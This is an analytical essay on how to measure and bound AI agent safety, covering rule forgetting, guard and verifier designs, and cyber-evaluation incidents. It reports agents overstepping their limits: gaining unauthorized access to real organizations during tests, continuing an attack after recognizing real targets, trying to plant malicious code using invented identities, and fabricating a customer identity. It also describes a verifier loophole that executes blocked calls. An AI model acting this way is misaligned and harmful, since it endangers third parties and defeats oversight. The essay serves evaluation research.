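A bound over every permitted controller already covers a model that forgets a user's rule. But the software must still record in the abstract state that the rule is in force, because a deletion without approval is a violation only if the user asked for approval. The software should record the rule when the user states it and keep it until the user withdraws it. If it rebuilds the state from recent messages or the model's summary, it can lose the rule just as the model does.

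A forecast of one agent's behaviour, such as ProbGuard's Markov chain, needs to include both the rule and how far back it is, because the risk depends on both. Suppose the logs of GPT-5.5 contain equal numbers of short and long histories in which the user didn't repeat the rule. A chain that treats them as one state would predict a 6.7 percent risk for both, although the measured rates are 1.0 percent for short histories and 12.4 percent for long ones.

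### Does the risk keep growing?

Shen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on risk. Suppose that after every history without a violation, the next opportunity to break the rule carries at least a probability ε of a violation. Over *n* opportunities,

$$\Pr[\text{at least one violation}]\ge 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The opportunities need not be independent. As *n* grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, so no upper limit below 100 percent can hold for such an agent in sessions of unlimited length. A positive risk at every opportunity isn't enough for this result, because if the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each time, the total never exceeds 20 percent.

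The experiment doesn't show that real agents meet the condition. If each resumed task independently had GPT-5.5's average risk of 12.4 percent, ten tasks would have a 73 percent risk of at least one unsafe completion. But the failures cluster by scenario. The 95 percent interval for the model's GHOST rate, which accounts for this clustering, runs from 6.4 to 17.1 percent. About 137 independent trials would give an interval that wide, even though the study had 515 matched pairs. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to fail repeatedly in some scenarios and rarely in others. A user who only assigns tasks on which it rarely fails might see few violations, however long the session.

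Shen and colleagues' defence, STAR-Guard, keeps the rules outside the transcript. A language model extracts each rule, with its scope and the kind of action that triggers it, and the software adds the rule to the context when a relevant task resumes. A deterministic auditor checks each proposed tool call. If a step such as asking for approval is missing, the auditor carries it out first or, if it can't, blocks the call. When histories were long and the rule wasn't repeated, GPT-5.5's safe completions rose from 76.3 to 94.0 percent with STAR-Guard, and none of its 515 runs ended in an unsafe completion.

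With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the rate of unsafe completions fell from 31.1 to 1.9 percent. Each of the five repetitions had unsafe completions in two of the 103 scenarios, probably the same two each time, which suggests that the cause was rules the software missed or misread rather than chance. The auditor's guarantee holds only if the rules are extracted correctly, much as a proof from tool contracts holds only if the contracts are correct.

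### Blocked calls and unfinished tasks

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,970 sessions on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service under written policies, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. This is apparently the study behind the 94 percent blocking rate that Dantas and colleagues cite.

Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, ran every task three times in each of three designs. In the first and simplest, the model called tools directly. The second added a planning stage and a verifier, which was the same model called again to check each proposed action. The third also gave the verifier the domain's rules. A script then searched the logs for actions taken before an identity check, irreversible transactions made without explicit confirmation, and invented identifiers. The table compares the first and third designs.

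| Model and domain | Completed, direct | Completed safely, direct | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, verifier | Tokens, relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 |

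The verifier at least doubled token use but hardly changed how often the agents finished, and safe completions stayed below 5 percent. Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks were invented identifiers, which the script found in 93.7 percent of sessions. In one session, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this identity, and the benchmark scored the completed task as a success. Checking only the final state would not have detected the violation.

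Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of non-compliant proposals for the same model and domain. This figure can't use the same definition of a violation as the 93.7 percent. Even if every session without a verifier contained an invented identifier, about 90 percent of sessions with a verifier did too. An interception rate of 94.1 percent would then require at least 14 rejections per session with a verifier. The verifiers issued about 2,600 rejections in the whole study, which is fewer than four per session even if all of them came from this model's 690 retail sessions with a verifier. The interception rate probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers, so an operator who saw only that rate would badly misjudge the safeguard.

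The design also has a loophole that would void any worst-case bound. After three rejections in one turn, the software carries out the agent's last proposal anyway. Only 28 sessions reached this limit, so it hardly affected the averages. But a bound over all controllers has to include one that repeats a forbidden call until the software carries it out. Baheri and Wei's software halts the session instead.

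STAR-Guard may have had better results partly because it can carry out a missing step itself. Sah and colleagues left the agent to find a permitted alternative after each rejection, which it usually failed to do. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Test environments connected to the real world

In July 2026, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), the review found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by the contractor Irregular gave it access. OpenAI (2026) described a similar case at the same contractor, in which a fictional target's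 name happened to match a real domain and the model broke into the real website.

Any list of outcomes based on the intended design would have been wrong, because an attack on the named target could affect a company's server rather than a simulated machine. Unlisted outcomes like this one limit bounds computed from logs, and more logs from properly sealed runs would not have revealed it. An operator can sometimes check directly whether the environment matches its description, in this case by trying to reach an outside address before each run.

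The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also noted that it was on the live internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked. The misconfiguration made harm possible with all three, and the amount of harm depended on the controller. Testing only the prototype would have made the environment look safer than it was.

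Three incidents in 141,006 runs is an average of about one in 47,000. This combines runs in sealed environments, where this kind of harm was impossible, with runs in misconfigured ones, where it may have been common, so it isn't the risk of any particular session. The rate for misconfigured environments is the number of incidents divided by the number of runs in those environments.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

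AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models tried to attack two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

The 122 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, an average of 0.16 per run. This average estimates the expected cumulative cost if each one is assigned a cost of 1. Ten of the runs, or 8.2 percent, contained at least one unsanctioned action. This share estimates the probability of reaching the unsafe set if that set contains every unsanctioned action.

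Neither rate measures severity, which varies widely among the 19 cases. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of this case. In one of the least serious, an agent made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, but OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

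The choice of unsafe set matters even more. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, so if only actual harm counts as a violation, there were none in 122 runs, and the usual calculation gives a 95 percent upper limit of 2.4 percent on the violation rate. But the malicious code failed because a person refused to accept it, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A limit based on harm would therefore make the agents look safer because their intended victims were cautious.

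AISI also gives the number of runs for the two models involved. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run, so the other nine affected runs were from Mythos 5. The last column uses the standard formula for independent runs.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with any action | Share of runs | Nominal 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
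| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Pooling the models' results isn't justified. If the ten affected runs were spread at random over all 122, Mythos 5 would have at least nine of them only about once in 3,000 times. The pooled share also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. At the rate observed for Mythos 5, 122 runs of that model alone would have included about 25 affected ones.

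The separate rates also have problems, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents reused them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so that model's only affected run may have resulted partly from earlier runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the permitted scope. AISI's summary doesn't break down the affected runs by network or prompt. The runs show that such behaviour is possible under these conditions, but they don't establish its rate in any other setting, and AISI doesn't claim that they do.

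### Average, any and all

Evaluators often repeat a test because agents vary from run to run, and they can summarize the results in three ways. The average is the share of attempts that succeed. An any-of-*k* measure counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and an all-of-*k* measure counts it only if every attempt does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the values are

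$$p,\qquad 1-(1-p)^k\qquad\text{and}\qquad p^k.$$

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview show how much the chance of at least one success in several attempts can differ from the chance that every attempt succeeds. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an earlier version completed a 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 steps per attempt. If three of those ten attempts are picked at random, the chance that they include at least one success is about 71%, and the chance that all three are successes is about 0.8%. For the newer version, Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's figure of six in ten, which raises those chances to about 97% and 17%.

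| Version | Average | Any of three | All of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |
| Newer | 60% | 97% | 17% |

For a dangerous capability, the relevant measure is usually any-of-*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sessions succeeds, since an attacker may need only one success. For safe behaviour it is all-of-*k*, the probability that every session is safe, because four safe sessions don't undo the harm if an agent deletes a database in the fifth. The probability that all *k* sessions avoid harm is 1 minus the probability that at least one causes it.

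An average can't be converted into either of the other two measures without information about each task. For example, GPT-5.5's unsafe completion rate averaged 12.4 percent over five repetitions. If the same scenarios fail every time, the share of scenarios with at least one failure in five runs is also 12.4 percent. If failures are independent and equally likely in all scenarios, that share is 48 percent. Shen and colleagues and Sah and colleagues both give the average in their main results. Publishing the number of failures for each scenario would let readers calculate all three measures.

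Sah and colleagues use SR@10 for the share of tasks completed within ten turns of one session, which a reader could mistake for success in at least one of ten attempts. The turn limit also affects the reported rate. In the airline tasks without a verifier, GLM-4-9B completed 14.7 percent within ten turns and 28.7 percent within thirty.

### High safety scores and their judges

An agent can also score well on safety by doing little. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built 1,000 groups of related tasks that use the same tools. Each group includes a task that looks routine but requires something forbidden, and one that looks risky but is authorized. GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5 percent of the first kind but completed only 28.7 percent of the second. With OpenClaw, a different software framework around the same model, it completed 36.6 percent at the same level of safety.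 A result therefore applies to the model and its surrounding software together, and an operator who changes the software needs a new test.

A 99.5 percent safety rate leaves about five failures in 1,000 tasks, so a small judging error could change the result substantially. An automatic judge scores risk from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more passes. Human and automatic scores were within one point in 96.7 percent of comparisons, but that includes any pair of 1 and 2, where only the 2 passes. The scores differed by more than a point in the other 3.3 percent, which is more than six times the reported failure rate.

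*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* uses a fixed program to check each test case. The program examines the tool calls and the final state, and ignores what the agent claims to have done. The results are repeatable but not necessarily correct, because a language model writes the program and a mistake in it would affect every run of that case in the same way.

### What a usable report states

To act on a safety result, a reader has to know which event it counts, how long the sessions were, and what would make the result invalid. The table lists these and other necessary items and applies them to the published result for GPT-5.5 with STAR-Guard.

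| Item | What to state | GPT-5.5 with STAR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | The event counted, and who or what detects it | A completed task in which a tool call or the final state breaks an earlier rule, as judged by a program |
| Session length | The largest number of calls or turns covered | One resumed task after 56 to 160 harmless turns |
| Worst case | Whether it ranges over trajectories, controllers, transition models or starting conditions | None of these; the result is an average for one model |
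| Bound and confidence | The upper limit and its confidence level | No case observed; at most 2.9% at 95% confidence |
| Number of sessions | The total, and how many are independent | 515 runs, from 103 scenarios with five runs each |
| Untested states | Conditions that the test didn't include | Hostile users or tool results, much longer histories, several resumed tasks in a row |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the bound to hold | The scenarios are representative of real use, and the program judges them correctly |
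| Severity | The worst plausible loss, and whether anyone can undo it | Not graded; every violation counts the same |
| What voids the claim | Changes that require a new test | A new model, prompt, tool or method of extracting rules |

The limit of 2.9 percent follows from the number of scenarios. If all 515 runs were independent, it would be 0.58 percent. But the failures without STAR-Guard clustered strongly by scenario, so the cautious choice is to count each scenario once:

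$$1-0.05^{1/103}\approx 0.029.$$

The first row has a larger effect than this correction. SCARBench counts a run as an unsafe completion only if the agent finishes the task. If the agent breaks the rule and then fails to finish, the run is counted separately as an unsafe attempt, although it can still do harm, such as deleting a user's e-mails. With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 completed 94.0 percent of the tasks safely and none unsafely, which leaves about 31 runs in which it didn't finish. Based on these two headline rates alone, the share of all runs with a violation could be anything from zero to 6 percent.

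The results therefore support a narrower claim than "no violations". In 515 runs of 103 scenarios without an attacker, GPT-5.5 with STAR-Guard never completed a resumed task while breaking an earlier rule. At 95 percent confidence, the rate of such completions in similar scenarios is at most 2.9 percent.
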